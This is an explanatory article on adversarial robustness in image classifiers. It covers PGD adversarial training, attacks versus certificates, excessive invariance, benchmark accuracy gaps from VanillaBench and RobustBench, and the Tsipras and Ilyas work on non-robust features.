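# Conflicts between adversarial robustness, accuracy and excessive invariance in neural networks

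## Local robustness as a partial specification

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone has deliberately made small changes to its input. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. About 2013 they found that a change too faint for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate classifier return an absurd label. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the standard example, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon once someone has added a little carefully computed noise. The usual response is to train the network to give the same answer for every input within a small fixed distance of a known one, a property called local robustness. This tends to make the network less accurate on unaltered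 pictures. The network may also keep its answer when a change that counts as small has in fact turned the picture into something else.

### What a classifier can be checked against

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three if it is in colour. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes the network as a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the highest-scoring class is the label. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples.

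Most of the research uses three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains more than a million photographs in a thousand classes.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the correct label with an oracle, a function O that gives every possible input its true label, or a "garbage" label if the input shows nothing of the relevant kind. For digits, the oracle is people. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label for an altered digit only when more than 70% of the people they asked agreed on it. The oracle covers far more inputs than the dataset does, since people can also label digits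 that nobody would ordinarily write.

For some tasks a formula can replace the oracle. Bollig gives the example of a network that should return the larger of two numbers, which a small ReLU network does exactly by computing max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. Nobody has such a formula for "this is a picture of a 3". People recognise thin 3s, tilted 3s and 3s with a loop in the middle without being able to list the pixel patterns that qualify, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down the rule would probably not need the network. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, call full specifications for images and text often "impractical—if not impossible". *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) attributes the difficulty to the fact that people use neural networks to find patterns they cannot easily see themselves.

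Even without defining correctness, we can check properties that a correct classifier would have. Such a specification has two parts, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a verifier as either certifying that every input meeting the input condition yields an output meeting the output condition, or returning a counterexample. Bollig's examples include a fairness property, under which a loan decision must not change when only the applicant's gender or ethnicity does. A network can satisfy this property and still make terrible loan decisions. Such a property is a partial specification, meaning that it can be checked but covers only part of what a correct model must do.

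Local robustness is the partial specification that has received most of the attention. For a classifier f, a known input x and a radius ε, it requires that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The formula for local robustness does not include the oracle, which is why a computer can check it. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) adds that, because x is a fixed input whose class is known, running the network once on a suspect x′ is enough to determine whether x′ is a counterexample. Alberti and colleagues think that verification research remains centred on robustness for reasons like these, and they want richer properties. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) counts finding the right properties among the field's hardest and least discussed problems.

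### Measuring a small change

The double bars in the formula stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. If three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1 change by 0.3, 0 and −0.4, the ℓ0 norm is 2, the number of pixels that changed. (ℓ0 is not technically a norm, but it is usually called one.) The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4.

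Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255. An ℓ∞ radius of ε = 8/255 therefore allows each value to move up or down by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range, and all values can move at once. At the much larger radius of ε = 0.3, any black pixel can become dark grey and any white pixel can fall to 0.7. Changes this large do less harm to MNIST images than they would to photographs, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white.

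Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the settings used by RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, as 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. A radius means little without its norm. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 radius. But the ℓ2 radius lets a single number change by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the ℓ∞ radius allows. Some harmless changes fall outside all of these limits. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives the example of rotating the picture, and adds that such norms make little sense for text or source code.

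There is also an upper limit on the size of perturbation a useful classifier can withstand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an adversary who can change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier can usefully classify.

### Training against the worst change

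Ordinary training minimises the standard risk, the average loss over pictures x and labels y from the data:

standard risk = E[ L(θ, x, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, E for the average, and L for a loss that grows as the network puts less probability on the right label. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 at a probability of 90% and 2.3 at 10%. The robust risk replaces each picture with the worst one inside the radius:

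robust risk = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the standard risk is one minus the standard accuracy, and the robust risk is one minus the robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy because δ = 0 is among the allowed changes. The set of allowed changes does not have to be a norm ball. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) call the right choice domain-specific in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

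Adversarial training tries to minimise the robust risk directly. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, each round starts with a search. For every picture in the current batch, the algorithm picks a random starting point x′ within the radius and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would make the network's answer worse. It then moves every pixel a fixed step α in the harmful direction and pulls any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge:

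new x′ = Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) ),

where ∇L is the gradient and Π is the pulling-back, or projection. This is projected gradient descent, PGD for short (strictly an ascent, since the loss goes up). On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. A pixel with value 120 may then range from 112 to 128. If it starts at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, it goes to 125, then 127, then would reach 129 and stops at 128. On MNIST they used ε = 0.3 and forty steps of 0.01.

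After the search, the algorithm computes the loss on the altered picture with the original label y and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. It searches again for the next batch because the updated network has different weak points. With seven search steps and one update, each round on CIFAR-10 takes about eight times as much computation as a round of ordinary training.

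Whether this minimises the robust risk is partly an empirical question. Danskin's theorem guarantees that the update goes in a useful direction if the search finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on altered pictures still fell steadily during training. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the highest loss that a gradient-based search can find, though it cannot rule out a point with higher loss elsewhere in the ball. Training with a single large step instead of several small ones takes less computation, but at large radii the networks fitted the narrow set of pictures that one step produces and had no robustness against PGD.

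The loss in standard accuracy depends on the dataset and radius. For networks with the same architecture, Bunzel puts the average loss between 4 and 14 percentage points.

### Attacks and certificates

Robust accuracy is defined using a maximum that nobody can compute exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it either from above or from below.

An attack searches for a change to a picture that makes the network answer wrongly. If it succeeds, the network is not robust at that picture. If it fails, a better attack might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Mangal and colleagues stress. For example, at one fixed radius, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

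Weak attacks have repeatedly misled researchers about robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and to networks so confident that the loss surface becomes flat. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a thousand leaves every label the same, but the probability of the chosen class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so the search has no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of one published CIFAR-10 model by a constant before attacking it, PGD started to work again.

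Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of which uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The others are FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which doesn't. Croce and Hein ran the combination on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. It has since become the standard test, and RobustBench uses it to score models.

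A certificate proves that no change within the radius alters the answer. The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a network picks class A over class B whenever 2a − b is positive, and the two inputs are a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. With ε = 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5, so 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1 and the answer is certified. With ε = 0.3, the lower end falls to −0.1 and the proof fails. In this one-layer case, some permitted change does flip the answer. In a deep network, the proof can fail even when no permitted change flips the answer, because the ranges at each layer combine extreme values that no single input produces together.

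Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if it approves only inputs where the network is locally robust, and complete if it has found a counterexample whenever it withholds approval. Complete certification is NP-complete, so all known methods can become impractically slow as networks grow, and certifiers for large networks are usually incomplete. Some add random noise to many copies of an image and derive a guarantee that holds with high probability. This takes so much sampling that researchers typically test it on 1% of ImageNet's validation images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which the network is correct and its prediction is provably constant within the radius. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, describe it as a lower bound on robust accuracy against any attack within that radius. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under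 attack.

### Two ways to be wrong

Both numbers are computed as if the original label were correct throughout the ball. This assumption does not interfere with measuring one kind of error, but it leaves another kind uncounted. Tramèr and colleagues define both kinds of error for a picture x that the classifier labels correctly and an altered picture x′ within distance ε of x.

| | Sensitivity-based adversarial example | Invariance-based adversarial example |
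|---|---|---|
| True label, from the oracle | stays the same: O(x′) = O(x) | changes to another real class: O(x′) ≠ O(x) |
| Classifier's label | changes: f(x′) ≠ f(x) | stays the same: f(x′) = f(x) |
| Fault in the classifier | responds to a change that does not matter | ignores a change that does |

The panda is a sensitivity-based adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues show an invariance-based one, in which changing 20 pixels of an MNIST 3 (an ℓ0 distance of 20) makes it a 5 to human eyes. Overly invariant models still label it a 3.

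The top left cell of the table depends on an unstated assumption. The usual definition of an adversarial example omits the oracle, because no program can consult it, and requires only that some perturbation within ε change the classifier's label. For this to count as an error, every perturbation within ε must preserve the true label. Tsipras and colleagues assume the same when they describe robust training as a way to build into a model the invariances that people already have. They choose ℓp perturbations small enough that people should not react to them.

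The robust risk assumes that changes within ε leave a picture's true label the same. This is often reasonable, since a change of 8/255 is unlikely to turn a photograph of a frog into one of a truck. But the assumption holds for a given picture only while ε is below the label-change distance, the size of the smallest change that gives the picture a different true label, and the training procedure doesn't check this. If a change within ε turns a 3 into a 5, the robust risk still pairs the altered picture with the label 3. Training then pushes the network to label a 5 as a 3, and the evaluation counts the answer "5" as a failure.

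In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) consider the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label, say 3, for every input. Because no change to the input alters the label, the classifier is locally robust at every picture and every radius, and a sound certifier could approve it everywhere. Yet it is right on only about one in ten MNIST digits, and it still answers "3" when a 3 is redrawn as any other digit. Mądry and colleagues got such constant classifiers when they trained very small networks against PGD, although ordinary training on the same architecture gave an accurate classifier.

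Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness involves at least three quantities, namely accuracy, sensitivity and invariance. Robust accuracy measures the first two. The constant classifier scores poorly on it because it gets nine in ten unaltered digits wrong, but robust accuracy can miss excessive invariance in a classifier that is otherwise good. Their example is an MNIST network that first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. The rounding removes most small ℓ∞ changes, which makes the network highly robust. It also removes strokes drawn in a grey just below the threshold, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to an image of a 1.

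## How much accuracy robust training costs

Many researchers initially expected adversarial training to improve standard accuracy as well. Adding harmlessly altered copies of the training pictures usually helps a network, and the PGD search finds the copies that confuse it most. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues tested this expectation by comparing the standard accuracy of networks trained with and without the search on training sets of different sizes. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into broad animal groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

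Adversarial training improved accuracy when the training sets were smallest, clearly on MNIST and less so on the other two datasets. As the training sets grew, the benefit shrank, and with all the data the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones. The pattern was similar for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes.

With the full CIFAR-10 training set, the loss grew quickly with the ℓ∞ radius:

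| Radius | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

Robust training at a radius of 8/255 lowered the network's standard accuracy by 12.6 points and raised its robust accuracy by about 42 points. Tsipras and colleagues also trained with unaltered images in half of each batch. At the same radius, this brought standard accuracy back up to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%, so the loss in robust accuracy offset most of the gain in standard accuracy.

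On MNIST, adversarial training reduced accuracy only at large radii. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate than the standard one, at 99.36% against 99.31%, but that is a difference of five images out of 10,000, too few to mean much. At 0.3, it was almost two percentage points less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues attribute the losses in accuracy to features that predict the label well but that a small change to the input can reverse.

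### Choosing an ordinary model to compare with

Tsipras and colleagues trained both the ordinary and the robust network themselves, so the comparison was straightforward. Most papers on robust training report the standard and robust accuracy of a new model but not the accuracy of an ordinary version. Bunzel points out that a reader who sees a standard accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether robust training lowered it by 2 points or 10.

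VanillaBench, which Bunzel compiled in July 2026, is an attempt to fill in the missing numbers for all 186 robust models then on RobustBench. The models fall into four tracks, each with its own dataset, norm and radius. CIFAR-100, which one track uses, has as many pictures as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over 100 classes, so a network sees a tenth as many examples of each. For every model, Bunzel computes

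gap = a − r,

where a is the standard accuracy of the robust model and r is that of an ordinary reference model. A negative gap is a loss.

Bunzel uses several references. Some come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark results, and include the best and the median ordinary accuracy for each dataset. Another is the best ordinary model up to the year in which the robust model appeared. The architecture-matched reference is the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design as the robust one, or a similar design where no such figure exists. The averages, in percentage points, are:

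| Track | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

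The gap to the best model is much larger than the matched gap because it includes differences unrelated to robustness. On ImageNet the best ordinary model is CoCa, from 2022, with 91.0% accuracy. The networks that people have made robust would not reach that under ordinary training either, since their matched references have a median of 83.12%. Of the 17.88-point gap to CoCa, 8.52 points remain when the architecture is the same, and the other 9.36 separate CoCa from the ordinary versions of those networks. The matched gap is therefore the better estimate of how much robust training reduces accuracy. The gap to the best model is more relevant to someone choosing what to deploy, who could have used CoCa.

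Matching by year changes each average by at most 0.12 points, because ordinary accuracy on these datasets was already near its peak when most of the robust models came out.

### One model worked through

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench is a WideResNet-94-16, which is 94 layers deep and 16 times as wide as the basic version. Amini and colleagues (2024) made it by adding an operation called MeanSparse to a network that others had already trained. Its accuracy on the 10,000 test images is 93.60% without an attack and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

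On unaltered pictures, the best ordinary model has an accuracy of 99.50%, or 50 mistakes in 10,000, while the robust model has an accuracy of 93.60%. The robust model is 5.90 points less accurate and makes nearly thirteen times as many mistakes.

The matched comparison is harder because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-94-16. For the WideResNet-70-16, which is also very large, Bunzel substitutes the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. With the same substitute here, the robust model would be only 1.74 points less accurate, making 640 mistakes against the ordinary network's 466. An ordinary network as large as the robust one might well do better than 95.34%, so the true gap is probably larger.

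The robust accuracy also needs correcting. For each model, RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The lowest for this model is 73.10%, from versions of PGD that use an approximation to get usable gradients through MeanSparse. Without MeanSparse, the network has a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. On this evidence, adding MeanSparse improved neither number.

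### Problems with the averages

Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and public code collections instead of retraining the networks. Of the 186 models, 184 have architecture-matched references, but 94 of those references are proxies like the WideResNet-40-8. Leaving out the proxies changes the mean gap little on CIFAR-10, to 7.92 points for ℓ∞ (41 models) and 4.04 for ℓ2 (nine models), and not at all on ImageNet, where every match is direct. On CIFAR-100, it lowers the gap from 17.47 to 13.96 points, but only ten models remain.

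Much of that difference seems to come from Bunzel mistakenly using a CIFAR-10 accuracy as the reference for CIFAR-100. Bunzel places the top CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 with a standard accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its reference, so the reference must be 95.34%, which is the accuracy of the WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the best ordinary model of any design gets only 96.08%. The largest matched gap on the track, 34.48 points, also fits a reference of 95.34%, since RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with a standard accuracy of 60.86%.

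Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 models include a WideResNet-70-16. If Bunzel used the wrong reference accuracy for all nine, replacing it with 80.75% would reduce the mean gap from 17 to about 14 points. That is close to the gap for direct matches, so 14 is the better estimate.

Smaller choices also affect the measured gap. For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses the 96.00% accuracy its designers reported, while RobustBench lists one with 94.78%. This alone changes the gap by 1.2 points, which is a lot when the gap is only a few points. For ImageNet, Bunzel takes some of the references from networks trained with an older recipe, although better-trained versions were available and would have widened the gap.

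Extra training data complicates the comparison with the best ordinary models. Bunzel tries to exclude models that used extra data, but the best accuracy on every track stays the same. The most accurate ImageNet model is still CoCa, whose training data included a huge collection of outside images. The filter relies on labels from Papers with Code, which Bunzel acknowledges may be imperfect.

The averages also include failed defences. Four of the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 track have robust accuracy below 2% and standard accuracy between 89% and 94%, so they lost some accuracy and gained almost no robustness. Dropping them would widen the average gap by less than 0.2 points, but a mean over such different models is a poor guide to any particular one.

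VanillaBench is a single-author preprint, and some of its figure captions contradict its tables. One caption puts the highest standard accuracy among the robust CIFAR-10 models at 64%, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. The tables are more reliable than the captions, and the largest and smallest CIFAR-10 gaps match RobustBench's entries.

### More data and larger networks

Recent robust models lose less accuracy than the averages suggest. On RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a WideResNet-34-10, has a standard accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. By 2022, better training methods had raised this architecture's robust accuracy to 58.04% without extra training images, while its standard accuracy fell slightly to 85.32%. Another method from 2022 reached a standard accuracy of 88.71% and a robust accuracy of 57.81%.

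Adding training images improved both numbers much more. In 2023, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million extra computer-generated images reached a standard accuracy of 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 67.31%. Its standard accuracy was 2.3 percentage points below that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench and 3.6 points below that of the one Bunzel used.

Only the robust network was trained on the generated pictures here. An ordinary network might have benefited from them too, so the true loss of accuracy may be larger than 2 or 3 points. This may explain why the result looks inconsistent with that of Tsipras and colleagues, who gave both networks the same pictures and found that more data made adversarial training look worse.

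Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated how far this approach could go. They trained eight networks with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable weights on up to 100 million generated pictures, and varied the quality of the pictures as well. They then fitted formulas for the loss on test pictures. With perfect generated pictures, their main formula reduces to

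L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α, β and E are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains however large they get. The loss in question combines performance on unaltered and attacked pictures.

The fit showed that the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, while standard accuracy fell slightly from 93.25% to 93.11%. Their largest network, to which Amini and colleagues later added MeanSparse, was trained on 500 million images and reached 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. From the first of these three networks to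 the last, robust accuracy rose by three points with no loss of standard accuracy, although all three had lower standard accuracy than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10.

Scale alone will not raise robust accuracy much further. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that it levels off near 90% on CIFAR-10, which is also roughly their estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors. Their own largest network needed slightly more than 10²¹. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is a long extrapolation from one family of networks on one small dataset, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the computation would still be impractical.

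As of April 2026, RobustBench's main tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had no model newer than 2024. The best CIFAR-100 model there has a standard accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. Some entries that combine an ordinary network with a robust one reach 83% to 85% standard accuracy, and in the best case they lose little or no robust accuracy.

### Larger pictures and newer architectures

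The comparison on ImageNet is cleaner when the same researchers train the same networks both with and without adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) does this for three sizes of XCiT, a type of transformer, which processes a picture by comparing its parts with one another. With ordinary training, the three networks reached accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%. The paper estimates that adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 10 points, slightly more than Bunzel's average of 8.52.

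Adversarial training can still raise standard accuracy on ImageNet when ordinary training gives a weak network. *RobustART* (2021) reports that the transformer ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% with ordinary training and 70.0% with training that also used adversarially altered images. But 66.7% is poor for a network of this kind, since the smallest XCiT reached 80% with ordinary training. The altered images probably made up for something missing from the original training, as they did in the small-data experiments on MNIST.

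The largest ImageNet result comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large transformer, ViT-g/14, on a web collection called DataComp-1B. To save computation, they used 5.12 billion images only 84 pixels wide, then far fewer at higher resolution. The network has a standard accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy of 71.0%, and the paper reports a gain of 11.4 points over the previous ℓ∞ record. The most robust ImageNet model in VanillaBench has a standard accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%.

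The ViT-g/14's standard accuracy is higher than the median of Bunzel's matched references, 83.12%, but this doesn't mean that robust training didn't reduce it, because those references are for smaller networks that were mostly trained on much less data. The ViT-g/14 is 7.1 points less accurate than CoCa.

Pretraining on a more ordinary scale does not remove the loss either. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained an ImageNet-pretrained transformer on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, using a single graphics card. The model reached 85.04% standard accuracy and 43.60% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. These results are close to those of Mądry and colleagues in 2018 and far below those of the best models on RobustBench.

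### The cost of a certificate

Training for certified robustness has reduced accuracy far more. RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table includes a five-layer network from 2020 that was trained to be provably robust at a radius of 8/255. Its certified accuracy is 32.24%. Its standard accuracy is 44.73%, which is 54.77 points below that of the best ordinary model, the largest gap in VanillaBench.

Some of this gap comes from the small network, so it overstates how much accuracy certified training loses. Bunzel's matched average excludes this network, since the largest matched gap on the track is only 15.76 points. Still, the much larger adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has almost twice the small network's standard accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

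In return, the five-layer network's robust accuracy is known almost exactly, because its 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.4 points above the certified figure. The network of Mądry and colleagues has no certificate.

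## Features that predict well but are easily reversed

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the loss of standard accuracy to easily reversed features in the data, which most papers call "non-robust". A network that must keep its answer under every change within the radius cannot rely on these features, so it loses the accuracy they would have provided. To show that this loss can be unavoidable, they constructed a classification task in which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust.

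### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise,

x₂, x₃, … (d of them) are independent draws from N(ηy, 1).

N(ηy, 1) is the normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. The first feature usually equals the label, so it is a strong predictor. Each of the others is a weak predictor because η is much smaller than the standard deviation.

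With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time, but averaging 10,000 of them cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

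Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. If the label is +1, the adversary subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature. This is just 6% of a weak feature's standard deviation, but it moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which is three of the average's standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature drops from 1 to 0.94 but keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still right 95% of the time, and this holds for any ε below 1.

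### The theorem and its proof

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task, and ε is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p).

The proof considers a single adversary, who shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label. Call an example "agreeing" if its strong feature matches its label, which happens with probability p, and "conflicting" if it does not. Let A be the classifier's error rate on agreeing examples and B its error rate on conflicting ones, each averaged over the two labels. Then

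standard error = pA + (1 − p)B.

Suppose the adversary alters an agreeing example with label +1. Its strong feature is +1, and its weak features now follow the distribution for label −1. A conflicting example with label −1 looks exactly the same, so the classifier must treat the two alike. Whenever it answers +1 it is right about the altered example and wrong about the conflicting one. Its accuracy on altered agreeing examples is therefore B, its error rate on ordinary conflicting ones. By the same argument, its accuracy on altered conflicting examples is A, and

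accuracy against this adversary = pB + (1 − p)A.

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives pB + A·p²/(1 − p). Since p is at least ½, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least as large as the accuracy against the adversary. The standard error is at most δ, so the accuracy against the adversary is at most δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so each point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy by 19 points. The bound is 95% for a classifier with 95% standard accuracy, 76% at 96%, and 19% at 99%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% bound. If the strong feature were always right, the bound would not limit robust accuracy, and there would be no conflict.

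More data cannot help, because the proof covers every possible classifier, including the one that would minimise errors given complete knowledge of the distribution. In the worked example, that classifier relies almost entirely on the weak features, which typically shift its log-odds by 18, against 2.9 for the strong feature. It is right about 99.95% of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most about 1%. A learner that minimises ordinary errors gets closer to this fragile classifier as its dataset grows. To become robust here, the learner has to minimise something other than ordinary errors, although in other settings robustness can be hard to learn because there are too few examples.

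Tsipras and colleagues proved a second theorem for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. With slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d) and p no higher than 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, which makes both accuracies equal to p.

The theorem assumes that the original label is still correct after the attack, even though the altered weak features have the same distribution as those of the other class. This makes sense if the oracle uses the strong feature, much as people still see a panda after noise is added to the image. If the oracle used the weak features instead, the strong feature would be overly robust, meaning that it predicts the label but stays the same under changes that alter the label.

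To check this on real data, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, treating each pixel as a feature. An adversary can reduce each pixel's contribution by ε times its weight, so a pixel should only help a robust classifier if its correlation with the label is above roughly ε. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to barely correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. They then trained an ordinary classifier on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier, and adding more pixels raised its standard accuracy and lowered its robustness. This matches the theory, but a linear classifier for two digits is much simpler than a deep network, and some of the weight on weak pixels may come from noise in a finite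 training set.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

For evidence from deep networks, the main source is Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

and it is fragile if it is useful but the adversary can make this average negative:

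E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] < 0.

In the worked example, each weak feature scores 0.03 before the attack and −0.03 after it. The strong feature scores 0.90 and 0.84.

Nobody can list the features that a deep network uses, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for fragile ones indirectly. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they picked a class at random and used PGD to find a change, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, that made the network assign the picture to that class. They then saved the altered picture with the new class as its label. A picture labeled "truck" might still look like an ordinary frog, so the labels in the new dataset appear random to a person.

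Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on the original test pictures with their correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original dataset. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing about real trucks. On Restricted ImageNet, the new network scored 87.9% against 96.6%. That result is harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the dataset are dogs, so the score may mostly reflect how well the network recognises dogs.

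One objection to this version of the experiment is that the attack might add faint traces of the target class's robust features, so that the new network learns a little from truck shapes after all. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version that avoids the objection by replacing each class with the next one on the list, so that every frog became a "horse". A network that learned the visible shapes would then call test frogs horses and score close to zero. Their network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so it had learned from changes that people can hardly see, even though the visible shapes also predicted its training labels.

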